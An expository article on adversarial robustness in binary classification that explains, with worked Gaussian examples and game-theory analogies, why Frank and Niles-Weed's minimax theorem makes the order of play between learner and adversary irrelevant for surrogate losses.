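# Adversarial classification with a surrogate loss as a zero-sum game, and why the order of play does not matter

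## Robust classification, surrogate losses and zero-sum games

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as stop signs and all other signs. Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often alter the answer with a change too small for a person to notice. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) mentions a yellow sticker that makes a network misread a stop sign. Robust classification is the study of classifiers that keep their error low when an attacker tampers with the inputs.

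Adversarial classification can be treated as a game between two players. The learner picks the classifier, the adversary shifts the data within a fixed distance, and the adversary gains whatever the learner loses. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that for binary classification the loss under optimal play is the same whichever player moves first, even though the second player knows the first player's choice. Their theorem covers a wide family of the losses used in training, and extends a result that Pydi and Jog (2022) obtained for the number of classification errors in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*.

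### Classifying against an adversary

Inputs are points $\mathbf{x}$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, each with a label of $-1$ or $+1$. Two class distributions, $\mathbb{P}_0$ and $\mathbb{P}_1$, describe the data. For any region $S$, $\mathbb{P}_0(S)$ is the probability that a random example lies in $S$ and has label $-1$, and $\mathbb{P}_1(S)$ is the same for label $+1$. The total mass of each distribution is therefore the probability of its class. For example, if 30% of examples have label $+1$, the total mass of $\mathbb{P}_1$ is 0.3.

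The learner chooses a score function $f$, which assigns a real number to every input. The sign of the score is the predicted label, and a score of exactly zero counts as $-1$ by convention. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its expected value is the classification risk,

$$R(f)=\mathbb{P}_1\big(\{f\le 0\}\big)+\mathbb{P}_0\big(\{f>0\}\big),$$

the probability of an example labelled $+1$ with a score of zero or less, plus that of an example labelled $-1$ with a positive score.

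Without an adversary, we can in principle find the best $f$ one point at a time, because its value at one point doesn't restrict its values elsewhere. Let $\mathbb{P}=\mathbb{P}_0+\mathbb{P}_1$ be the distribution of all inputs, and let $\eta(\mathbf{x})=d\mathbb{P}_1/d\mathbb{P}$ be the conditional probability that an input at $\mathbf{x}$ has label $+1$. Where $\eta=0.9$, predicting $+1$ is wrong a tenth of the time and predicting $-1$ is wrong nine tenths of the time. In general, the smallest error attainable at a point is $C^*(\eta)=\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, and the smallest possible risk is the average of this quantity, $\int C^*(\eta)\,d\mathbb{P}$.

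Now let an adversary act. In the attack that Frank and Niles-Weed study, the adversary knows both $f$ and the true label of each input, and may add to the input any vector $\mathbf{h}$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. An input counts as an error if some permitted move carries it to a place where $f$ has the wrong sign. The adversarial classification risk is the expected zero-one loss under the worst such moves:

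$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{P}_1\big(\{\mathbf{x}: f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\le 0\text{ for some }\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon\}\big)+\mathbb{P}_0\big(\{\mathbf{x}: f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})>0\text{ for some }\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon\}\big).$$

A classifier that makes this number as small as possible is an adversarial Bayes classifier.

The point-by-point recipe no longer works, because the loss of an input at $\mathbf{x}$ depends on the scores in the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. Changing $f$ at one point therefore changes the loss of every input within reach of that point, and those inputs may belong to both classes. A classifier that is perfect on clean data can still have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog point out that under this definition the risk can be zero only if the two classes occupy regions at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. If two inputs of opposite classes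 are closer than that, both can be moved to a common point, and whichever label $f$ gives that point, one of them can be misclassified. Some rival definitions of adversarial risk lack this property.

We can also describe the adversary as replacing $\mathbb{P}_1$ with a distribution $\mathbb{P}_1'$ by moving no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, and doing the same to $\mathbb{P}_0$. Formally, there must be a joint distribution of pairs $(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')$, with $\mathbf{x}$ distributed as $\mathbb{P}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ as $\mathbb{P}_1'$, in which the two members of almost every pair are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The distributions $\mathbb{P}_1'$ that satisfy this form the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\mathbb{P}_1$, written $\mathcal{B}^\infty_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P}_1)$. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the two descriptions agree, so for any Borel function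 (practically any function one could write down), averaging its largest value within $\varepsilon$ of each input gives the same number as taking its largest average over the $W_\infty$ ball. These balls will later serve as the adversary's set of moves in the game.

### Why training uses a surrogate, and what it costs at a single point

Practitioners don't train networks by minimising the zero-one loss directly. On a finite sample the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a second, more practical reason. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the loss. The zero-one loss is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and gradient descent has no direction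 to follow.

The usual remedy is a surrogate loss $\phi$, a decreasing function of the score times the label. That product, the margin, is large and positive when the classifier is confidently right and large and negative when it is confidently wrong. The surrogate risk is

$$R_\phi(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big(y\,f(\mathbf{x})\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is the label of $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random examples. An example labelled $+1$ thus contributes $\phi(f(\mathbf{x}))$, and one labelled $-1$ contributes $\phi(-f(\mathbf{x}))$. The adversarial surrogate risk puts the worst permitted move inside the average:

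$$R_\phi^{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y\,f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\big)\Big].$$

(Here sup and inf denote a maximum and a minimum that need not be attained.) Adversarial training, the standard way of making networks robust, minimises a sample version of $R_\phi^\varepsilon$. A later section discusses whether a small $R_\phi^\varepsilon$ also leads to a small $R^\varepsilon$, that is, whether $\phi$ is adversarially consistent.

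Frank and Niles-Weed require $\phi$ to be non-increasing and non-negative, to tend to zero as the margin grows, and to take the lower value at any jump. They do not require it to be convex. Most textbook losses meet these conditions, including the exponential, hinge and logistic losses that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) plot beside the zero-one loss in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. The quadratic loss $(1-\alpha)^2$, which *Surrogate Losses in Passive and Active Learning* (2012) lists among the losses in common use, does not meet them because it increases once the margin $\alpha$ passes 1.

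As with the zero-one loss, one can ask for the smallest expected loss at a single point. If the conditional probability there is $\eta$ and the learner gives the point the score $\alpha$, the expected surrogate loss is $\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$. The minimal conditional risk is what remains after the best choice of score:

$$C^*_\phi(\eta)=\inf_{\alpha}\big[\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)\big].$$

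For the exponential loss $\phi(\alpha)=e^{-\alpha}$, the quantity to minimise is $\eta e^{-\alpha}+(1-\eta)e^{\alpha}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\eta e^{-\alpha}=(1-\eta)e^{\alpha}$, so $e^{2\alpha}=\eta/(1-\eta)$ and the best score is $\alpha=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. Both terms then equal $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, so $C^*_\phi(\eta)=2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the same formula.

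For the hinge loss, the expected loss is $1+\alpha(1-2\eta)$ between $\alpha=-1$ and $\alpha=1$, and it is no lower outside that interval. Since this expression is linear in $\alpha$, the minimum is at an endpoint and equals the smaller of $2\eta$ and $2(1-\eta)$. A similar argument works for the $\rho$-margin loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to a chosen width $\rho>0$ and is flat on either side. The logistic loss can be minimized with the same calculus as the exponential loss, and its minimum is the binary entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a biased coin is.

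| Surrogate loss | $\phi(\alpha)$ | Best score if $\tfrac12<\eta<1$ | $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ | Value at $\eta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $\tfrac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ | 0.60 |
| Hinge | $\max(1-\alpha,0)$ | $1$ | $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | 0.20 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$ | 0.33 |
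| $\rho$-margin | $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$ | any $\alpha\ge\rho$ | $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | 0.10 |

All four functions are zero at $\eta=0$ and $\eta=1$, where the label is certain, and peak at $\eta=\tfrac12$, where the input carries no information about the label. To leave the learner with a large loss, an adversary should therefore make the two classes overlap, so that $\eta$ is close to $\tfrac12$ in as many places as the budget allows.

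When $\eta$ is 0 or 1, there may be no finite score that minimizes the expected loss. With the exponential loss and $\eta=1$, for example, the expected loss is $e^{-\alpha}$, which approaches zero as the score $\alpha$ grows but is positive at every finite score. Frank and Niles-Weed allow scores of $+\infty$ and $-\infty$ so that a best score always exists.

### Matching pennies

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of choices. One player's loss therefore determines both payoffs, and that player tries to minimize it while the other tries to maximize it.

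Matching pennies is the standard small example of a game in which the order of play matters. In the version in Rakhlin's *Online Methods in Machine Learning*, each player picks 0 or 1, and Player I loses 1 if the bits differ and nothing if they agree. If Player I has to announce a bit first, Player II picks the other one and the loss is 1. If Player II has to announce first, Player I copies the bit and the loss is 0, so in either case the player who commits first gets their worst possible result.

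That holds for pure strategies, where a player settles on a single option. With a mixed strategy, a player sets the probability of each option and draws one at random, and committing first means announcing the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If Player I announces that it will play 1 with probability $q$, the expected loss is $q$ when Player II answers with 0 and $1-q$ when it answers with 1, so Player II can secure $\max(q,1-q)$. Player I does best to announce $q=\tfrac12$, which gives an expected loss of $\tfrac12$. If Player II goes first instead and announces that it will play 1 with probability $p$, Player I picks the likelier bit and loses $\min(p,1-p)$ on average. Player II maximizes this at $p=\tfrac12$, where the expected loss is again $\tfrac12$, so there is no longer a penalty for going first.

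The expression $\min(p,1-p)$ is the same as $C^*$ for the zero-one loss, because a learner that knows $\eta$ at a point and has to guess the label there faces the same problem as Player I after Player II has announced $p=\eta$.

Roth (2017), in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*, works through a game that lacks the symmetry of matching pennies. Two candidates each choose a campaign theme. The first, who wants a large payoff, chooses between the economy and society, and the second chooses between morality and tax cuts. The economy yields 3 against morality and $-1$ against tax cuts, while society yields $-2$ against morality and 1 against tax cuts. With pure strategies, the first candidate can secure only $-1$ when moving first, but gets 1 when moving second. With mixing, the first candidate should choose the economy with the probability $p$ that makes the opponent's two replies give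 the same expected payoff. Solving $3p-2(1-p)=-p+(1-p)$ gives $p=\tfrac37$ and an expected payoff of $\tfrac17$. The same reasoning for the second candidate gives morality a probability of $\tfrac27$ and again an expected payoff of $\tfrac17$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two payoffs agree in every zero-sum game with finitely many options, provided that the players may mix. According to Roth, Émile Borel had proved a special case earlier and believed the general statement to be false.

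### Which half is trivial

Let $L(a,b)$ be the loss when the minimising player chooses $a$ and the maximising player chooses $b$. If the minimiser commits first, the loss under optimal play is $\inf_a\sup_b L(a,b)$. If the maximiser commits first, it is $\sup_b\inf_a L(a,b)$. One inequality between these numbers holds for any sets of choices and any function $L$ whatever:

$$\sup_b\inf_a L(a,b)\;\le\;\inf_a\sup_b L(a,b).$$

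To prove it, fix any $a_0$ and $b_0$. Then $\inf_a L(a,b_0)\le L(a_0,b_0)\le\sup_b L(a_0,b)$. The left side does not depend on $a_0$ and the right side does not depend on $b_0$, so taking the supremum over $b_0$ on the left and the infimum over $a_0$ on the right preserves the inequality.

This is weak duality. A player never does worse by moving second, because it has the same choices as when moving first and also knows the opponent's move. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, which is 1 in matching pennies with pure strategies and 2 in Roth's election game. If the gap is zero, the two sides are equal, and their common value is the value of the game.

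A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair $(a^*,b^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$L(a^*,b)\;\le\;L(a^*,b^*)\;\le\;L(a,b^*)\qquad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

In matching pennies, the saddle point is the pair of fair coins. If a game has a saddle point $(a^*,b^*)$, its duality gap is zero. The minimiser can keep the loss to at most $L(a^*,b^*)$ by committing to $a^*$, and the maximiser can keep it to at least $L(a^*,b^*)$ by committing to $b^*$. The minimax value is therefore no greater than the maximin value, and by weak duality it is no smaller, so the two are equal. A game can have zero gap without a saddle point, because the two values may be limits that no choice attains. The exponential loss at $\eta=1$ is an example if scores have to be finite.

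In the classification game, the learner chooses $f$ to minimise the loss, and the adversary chooses $\mathbb{P}_0'$ and $\mathbb{P}_1'$ from the two $W_\infty$ balls to maximise it. The loss is the ordinary surrogate risk on the shifted data, $\int\phi(f)\,d\mathbb{P}_1'+\int\phi(-f)\,d\mathbb{P}_0'$. If the learner moves first, optimal play gives the smallest possible adversarial surrogate risk. A deployed classifier faces this order, because an attacker can study it before acting. If the adversary moves first, the learner can fit $f$ to shifted data that is already fixed, which seems to put it in a much better position.

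Frank and Niles-Weed interpret their theorem to mean that "the player to pick first does not have an advantage." Pydi and Jog use nearly the same words for the zero-one loss. Read literally, this is weak duality, which holds in every zero-sum game, including matching pennies with pure strategies, where the player who goes first loses. Roth more carefully separates the obvious fact that playing second can only help from the surprising one that going first does no harm. A minimax theorem establishes the second fact by proving the reverse inequality. In the classification game, this means that a learner which must publish its score function before the attack ends up with no greater loss than one which sees the shifted data in advance.

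The claim holds only for optimal first moves. A learner that commits to a poor $f$ does worse, just as Player I does after announcing $q=0.9$. More surprisingly, the learner does not have to mix. It commits to one fixed score function, whereas committing to one fixed move in matching pennies guarantees a loss against an opponent who responds optimally. The adversary's ordinary moves already include something close to mixing, because a shifted distribution may split the mass at one point among several destinations. The learner cannot do this, but it may choose any Borel function, and a learner with a narrower choice can be worse off going first.

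## How the learner and the adversary play, with a worked example

A real attacker alters one input at a time, while the adversary in the game picks two whole distributions. We can see why these are equivalent by tracking where the probability mass goes.

### Couplings and the $W_\infty$ distance

A coupling is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of original and shifted inputs, as in the definition of the $W_\infty$ ball. The amount of mass that starts in region $A$ and ends in region $B$ is $\gamma(A\times B)$. The original and shifted distributions must have the same total mass because the adversary can move inputs but cannot add or remove any. Each class has its own coupling, so no input changes its label.

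Two distributions usually have many couplings. Take one with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and another with half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves everything a distance of 1 to the right. A second plan leaves the mass at 1 where it is and carries the mass at 0 all the way to 2. The average distance is 1 in both plans, but the longest move is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The $W_\infty$ distance is the longest move under the plan that keeps it shortest:

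$$W_\infty(\mathbb{Q},\mathbb{Q}')=\inf_{\gamma}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')\sim\gamma}\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\|,$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings and "ess sup" means the largest value once we ignore pairs of total mass zero. In the example it equals 1. Frank cites a proof that some coupling always attains the infimum. If two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, there is therefore an actual plan in which practically no mass moves farther than $\varepsilon$.

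The more familiar Wasserstein distances average the length of the moves, or a power of it, and $W_\infty$ is their limit as the power grows. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ on the average move, an adversary could move 1% of the inputs by $100\varepsilon$ and leave the rest alone. A $W_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ prevents this because it limits how far each input can move.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) derive the same restriction from a transport cost. The cost is zero for a move that keeps the label and covers a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and infinite for any other move. Every finite total budget therefore permits the same attacks. They also prove that the set of permitted attacks is convex. If the adversary follows one attack with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, the resulting distribution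 is also a permitted attack, so the adversary needs no mixed strategies on top of its ordinary moves.

### From the worst case for each input to the worst distribution

Lemma 3 of Frank and Niles-Weed is the exact form of the equality between the two descriptions of the attack. For a Borel function $g$ and a finite distribution $\mathbb{Q}$,

$$\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}g(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\,d\mathbb{Q}(\mathbf{x})\;=\;\sup_{\mathbb{Q}'\in\mathcal{B}^\infty_\varepsilon(\mathbb{Q})}\int g\,d\mathbb{Q}'.$$

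Suppose first that $g$ equals 1 on some region $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The right side is then the most mass the adversary can bring into $A$, and the left side is the mass that starts within $\varepsilon$ of a point of $A$. Pydi and Jog prove this version, which is sufficient for the zero-one loss.

One direction of the general lemma is easy. For any $\mathbb{Q}'$ in the ball, there is a coupling under which $\mathbf{x}'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathbf{x}$ for almost every pair $(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}')$. For these pairs, $g(\mathbf{x}')$ is at most the largest value of $g$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathbf{x}$. Averaging both quantities over the coupling shows that the left side of the lemma is at least as large as the right.

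For the other direction, the adversary has to build a distribution that does as well as the worst cases for single inputs. Since $g$ may not attain its supremum over the points within reach of $\mathbf{x}$, the adversary sends each $\mathbf{x}$ to a point where $g$ is within a small tolerance $\delta$ of that supremum. The harder problem is that separate choices at uncountably many points need not form a measurable function, and without one the resulting distribution is undefined. Frank and Niles-Weed use a measurable selection theorem, which guarantees that at least one near-best choice of destinations is measurable. Moving the mass by that rule gives a distribution in the ball whose average falls short of the left side by at most $\delta$ times the total mass. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the two sides are equal.

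A similar difficulty affects the left side. In two or more dimensions there are Borel sets $A$ for which the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ is not Borel, so the worst-case function may fail to be Borel even when $g$ is. Pydi and Jog criticize much of the earlier literature for ignoring this issue, which they say led to some incorrect proofs. The averages are still well defined because these larger sets are universally measurable, which means that every finite Borel measure assigns them a definite mass once we extend it to subsets of null sets.

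### Three kinds of adversary

Different authors have given the adversary different powers. Pydi and Jog compare three versions of the adversary, each able to do everything the one before it can.

| Adversary | What it chooses for each class | May it split the mass at one input? |
|---|---|---|
| Transport map | a function that sends each input to one destination within $\varepsilon$ | no |
| Markov kernel | for each input, a probability distribution over destinations within $\varepsilon$ | yes |
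| Distribution shift | a perturbed class distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball | yes |

So for a fixed classifier, the loss under the best transport map is at most the loss under the best kernel, which is at most the loss under the best distribution shift. Pydi and Jog prove that all three equal the average of the worst cases if the loss, as a function of the input, is upper semi-continuous, meaning that it takes the higher value at any jump. Such a loss reaches its maximum in every closed ball, so a map can send each input to a point in the ball around it where the loss is largest. For the zero-one loss, they need only assume that the region where the classifier predicts $+1$ is Borel. That loss has only two values, so it always reaches its maximum in the ball.

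In the surrogate game the learner may choose any Borel score function, so $\phi(f)$ need not be upper semi-continuous and a best map may not exist. But the near-best destinations in the proof of Lemma 3 form a map, so maps can get arbitrarily close to the worst case. An attacker therefore gains nothing from randomising once the classifier is fixed. Meunier and colleagues reach the same conclusion for bounded, upper semi-continuous losses, even when the classifier is random. They mention that an earlier paper on Markov-kernel attacks had left this question open because of the measurability problem.

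Another definition in the comparison counts an input as vulnerable if its distance to the wrong region is at most $\varepsilon$, even if no point of that region is within reach. For example, if the wrong region is the open interval from 0 to 1, an input at $-\varepsilon$ is exactly $\varepsilon$ away, so it counts as vulnerable, but a move of length $\varepsilon$ only gets to 0, which lies outside the interval. This definition always gives measurable sets, and Pydi and Jog show that it gives the same risk as the others when the class distributions have densities.

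All these equalities apply when the adversary can already see the classifier. If the adversary moves first, being able to split mass can help it a good deal. Meunier and colleagues write that such an attack "can (and should) be randomized", because it has to do well against many possible classifiers at once.

In a small example constructed for illustration, the two classes are equally likely and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.5$. All inputs labelled $-1$ are at 0, while half of those labelled $+1$ are at $-1$ and half are at $1$. An adversary that can split mass moves half of the inputs at 0 to $-0.5$ and half to $0.5$. It also moves the inputs at $-1$ to $-0.5$ and those at $1$ to $0.5$. The two labels are then equally common at both points, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

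An adversary restricted to maps must send all the inputs at 0 to a single place, and at most half of the $+1$ inputs can end up there too. If the learner moves second, it can predict $-1$ there and $+1$ everywhere else, and is wrong only a quarter of the time. If the learner moves first, its error is at least one half against either adversary, because splitting the inputs at a point gives the adversary no advantage once the classifier is known. The game with maps alone therefore has a duality gap of $\tfrac14$. The gap disappears when the adversary may choose any distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball.

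### The payoff in each order of play

Recall that the payoff, which the learner pays, is the surrogate loss on the perturbed data:

$$L(f,\mathbb{P}_0',\mathbb{P}_1')=\int\phi\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_1'(\mathbf{x})+\int\phi\big(-f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_0'(\mathbf{x}).$$

Suppose the learner commits first. The adversary then knows $f$ and wants to make both integrals large. Its choice of $\mathbb{P}_1'$ affects only the first integral and its choice of $\mathbb{P}_0'$ only the second, and neither choice restricts the other, so it can maximise the two separately. Applying Lemma 3 to $\phi(f)$ and then to $\phi(-f)$ gives

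$$\sup_{\mathbb{P}_0',\,\mathbb{P}_1'}L(f,\mathbb{P}_0',\mathbb{P}_1')=\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_1+\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(-f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_0=R_\phi^\varepsilon(f).$$

When the adversary plays its best response, the payoff equals the adversarial surrogate risk, so the learner must find the $f$ that minimizes this risk.

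Now suppose the adversary commits first. Write $\mathbb{P}'=\mathbb{P}_0'+\mathbb{P}_1'$ for the distribution of all perturbed inputs and $\eta'=d\mathbb{P}_1'/d\mathbb{P}'$ for the conditional probability of label $+1$ after the attack. The payoff becomes

$$L(f,\mathbb{P}_0',\mathbb{P}_1')=\int\Big[\eta'\,\phi(f)+(1-\eta')\,\phi(-f)\Big]\,d\mathbb{P}'.$$

The data no longer moves, so the score at a point affects only the loss on inputs that have ended up there. The learner can therefore minimise the risk separately at each point, which it can't do when the attack is still to come. At each point it picks the score that minimises the expression in brackets, which gives the minimal conditional risk $C^*_\phi(\eta')$.

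We still need these separate choices to form a legitimate score function. Where several scores are equally good, Frank and Niles-Weed take the smallest. They show that this smallest best score never decreases as $\eta'$ increases, so as a function of the input it is measurable. The learner can therefore play it, and the adversary, expecting this response, faces the problem

$$\sup_{\mathbb{P}_0',\,\mathbb{P}_1'}\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'.$$

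No score function appears in this expression. The adversary must arrange the data so that even the learner's best response leaves a large loss. For the zero-one loss, $C^*(\eta')=\min(\eta',1-\eta')$, and the integral is the mass that the two perturbed classes have in common.

By weak duality, the second problem never has a larger value than the first. The minimax theorem implies that the values are equal for all class distributions, and we can check the equality by hand in a simple enough game.

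### Two bell curves on a line

Let the inputs be real numbers and the two classes equally likely. Inputs labelled $-1$ are normally distributed with mean $-1$, and those labelled $+1$ with mean $1$, both with standard deviation 1. The budget is $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the loss is exponential, $\phi(\alpha)=e^{-\alpha}$. Frank derives the optimal attack on two normal classes for general means and budgets. The numbers below are original calculations for this case and are not from the paper.

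Without an adversary, the ratio of the two densities at $x$ is $e^{2x}$, so $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}=2x$. The best score under the exponential loss is half of this, $f(x)=x$. To find the loss, and several others later, it helps to have one formula. If the class means are at $-m$ and $m$ and the learner uses the score $f(x)=cx$, both classes have the same expected loss, and a standard calculation for normal distributions gives

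$$L=e^{\,c^2/2-cm}.$$

With $c=1$ and $m=1$ this is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$.

Let the adversary move first. It wants the classes to overlap, so it moves every input labelled $+1$ to the left by 0.5 and every input labelled $-1$ to the right by 0.5. The means are now at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The ratio of the densities has shrunk to $e^{x}$, and the learner's best response is $f(x)=x/2$. Its loss, with $c=m=0.5$, is

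$$e^{1/8-1/4}=e^{-1/8}\approx0.882.$$

No other score function, linear or not, does better against this attack, because $x/2$ is the best score at every point. The adversary can therefore guarantee a loss of at least 0.882. If it moved the inputs by only 0.25, it would guarantee less, because the learner could respond with $f(x)=0.75x$ and reduce the loss to about 0.755.

Now suppose the learner moves first and commits to $f(x)=x/2$. Because this score increases with $x$, the worst attack moves each input labelled $+1$ as far left as permitted and each input labelled $-1$ as far right as permitted. This is the same shift that the adversary chose before, so the loss is again 0.882. Since no attack within the budget does more damage to $x/2$, the learner can guarantee a loss of at most 0.882.

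Although we compared only a few score functions and attacks directly, the learner can guarantee a loss of at most $e^{-1/8} \approx 0.882$ against any attack, and the adversary can guarantee a loss of at least $e^{-1/8}$ against any score function. The value of the game is therefore $e^{-1/8}$ whichever player moves first.

This example also illustrates Lemma 3. When the learner uses $x/2$, moving an input by 0.5 in the bad direction lowers its margin by 0.25 and so multiplies its loss by $e^{1/4}\approx1.284$. The average loss of $x/2$ on unperturbed data is $e^{-3/8}\approx0.687$, so the average of the worst-case losses is $0.687\times1.284\approx0.882$. Averaging the loss over the shifted bell curves gives the same value.

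The next table sets the two score functions against the two attacks.

| Learner's score | No shift | Full shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=x$ | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| $f(x)=x/2$ | 0.687 | 0.882 |

The learner chooses the row to minimize the loss, and the adversary chooses the column to maximize it. If they start at $f(x)=x$ with no shift, the adversary can raise the loss from 0.607 to 1.000 by attacking. The learner can then cut it to 0.882 by switching to $x/2$. Neither player would then gain by changing, because returning to $x$ would raise the loss by 0.118 and stopping the attack would lower it by 0.195. This cell is the saddle point, and by the argument above it remains one in the full game, where every score function and every permitted attack is available.

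Against the full shift, $f(x)=x$ does no better than a score of zero everywhere, which always has a loss of 1. The scores $x$ and $x/2$ have the same sign at every point, so they predict the same labels. They differ only in confidence, and the exponential loss rises steeply with confidence in a wrong label. For example, suppose the adversary pushes an input labelled $+1$ from $-1$ to $-1.5$. Its loss is $e^{1.5}\approx4.48$ under $x$ and $e^{0.75}\approx2.12$ under $x/2$. In this game, the learner does better by predicting the same labels with less confidence, although this slightly raises its loss on clean data.

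### Other losses and larger budgets

The same attack is optimal for other losses, and only the learner's response changes. Under this attack, the conditional probability of label $+1$ exceeds $\tfrac12$ exactly when $x>0$. With the zero-one loss, the learner therefore predicts $+1$ when $x>0$ and $-1$ otherwise, and errs when a perturbed input lands on the wrong side of zero. For each class, this happens with probability 0.309, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-0.5$.

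Under the hinge loss, the best scores are $+1$ and $-1$, and each mistake has a loss of 2, so the value doubles to 0.617. If the learner commits to these scores first, the adversary can cause a mistake on any input labelled $+1$ that starts at 0.5 or below, and on any input labelled $-1$ that starts at $-0.5$ or above. Such inputs again have probability 0.309 in each class, so the expected loss is still 0.617 and the order of play makes no difference in this case either.

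| Loss | Learner's choice at $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Value at $\varepsilon=0$ | Value at $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Value at $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $x/2$ | 0.607 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Hinge | $+1$ if $x>0$, otherwise $-1$ | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1 |
| Zero-one | any score with the sign of $x$ | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.5 |

Frank's derivation covers all of these losses at once. For means $\mu_0<\mu_1$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting both classes towards each other by $\varepsilon$ gives

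$$\eta^*(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0-2\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}-x\Big)\Big)}.$$

As long as $\mu_1-\mu_0>2\varepsilon$, this function increases with $x$. For any loss, the learner's best score never decreases as $\eta^*$ increases, so it never decreases with $x$ either. The full shifts are therefore the worst moves against it, as in the numerical example, and the adversarial surrogate risk of the learner's best response equals the loss that the attack guarantees. Frank uses the minimax theorem to conclude that the attack is optimal, although weak duality would be enough. The paper's example also assumes that $\mu_1-\mu_0\le\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The bell curves above do not satisfy this assumption, but Frank uses it only for a later bound on errors, not to find the attack.

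The main text of the paper gives the condition for the attack as $\mu_1-\mu_0<2\varepsilon$. This appears to be a slip, because the appendix derives the result for $\mu_1-\mu_0>2\varepsilon$, and the claim would be false under the main text's condition. Suppose that $\varepsilon=2$ in the game above. A full shift would move the mean of the inputs labelled $+1$ from $1$ to $-1$, and the mean of the others from $-1$ to $1$. A learner moving second would then reverse its scores and bring the loss back down to 0.607.

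Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the adversary should move both means to zero and no further, which makes the two classes identical. The input then contains no information about the label, so $\eta'$ is $\tfrac12$ everywhere, and the learner can do no better than a score of zero under the exponential loss or a blind guess under the zero-one loss. A budget above 1 doesn't help the adversary, because a learner that ignores the input has the same loss however far the inputs move.

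At $\varepsilon=1$, the learner also has many equally good classifiers under the zero-one loss. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable. If the learner predicts $+1$ above some threshold $t$, the adversary can cause an error on an input labelled $+1$ with probability $P(Z\le t)$, and on one labelled $-1$ with probability $P(Z>t)$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the adversarial classification risk is one half for every $t$.

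## The minimax theorem and its proof

In the game with two bell curves, the learner could guarantee a loss of at most $e^{-1/8}$ and the adversary a loss of at least $e^{-1/8}$. That calculation relied on an attack that was easy to guess. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the two guarantees are equal for every pair of class distributions, even when nobody knows how to write down the best attack.

### The theorem and its assumptions

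Their Theorem 6 is the equation

$$\inf_{f\text{ Borel}}R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)\;=\;\sup_{\substack{\mathbb{P}_0'\in\mathcal{B}^\infty_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P}_0)\\ \mathbb{P}_1'\in\mathcal{B}^\infty_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P}_1)}}\int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,d\mathbb{P}'.$$

The left side is the loss when the learner commits first, and the right side is the loss when the adversary does. In terms of the payoff $L$, the theorem therefore gives $\inf_f\sup_{\mathbb{P}'_0,\mathbb{P}'_1}L=\sup_{\mathbb{P}'_0,\mathbb{P}'_1}\inf_fL$. When $\varepsilon=0$, the balls contain only the original distributions, and the equation reduces to the formula for ordinary classification.

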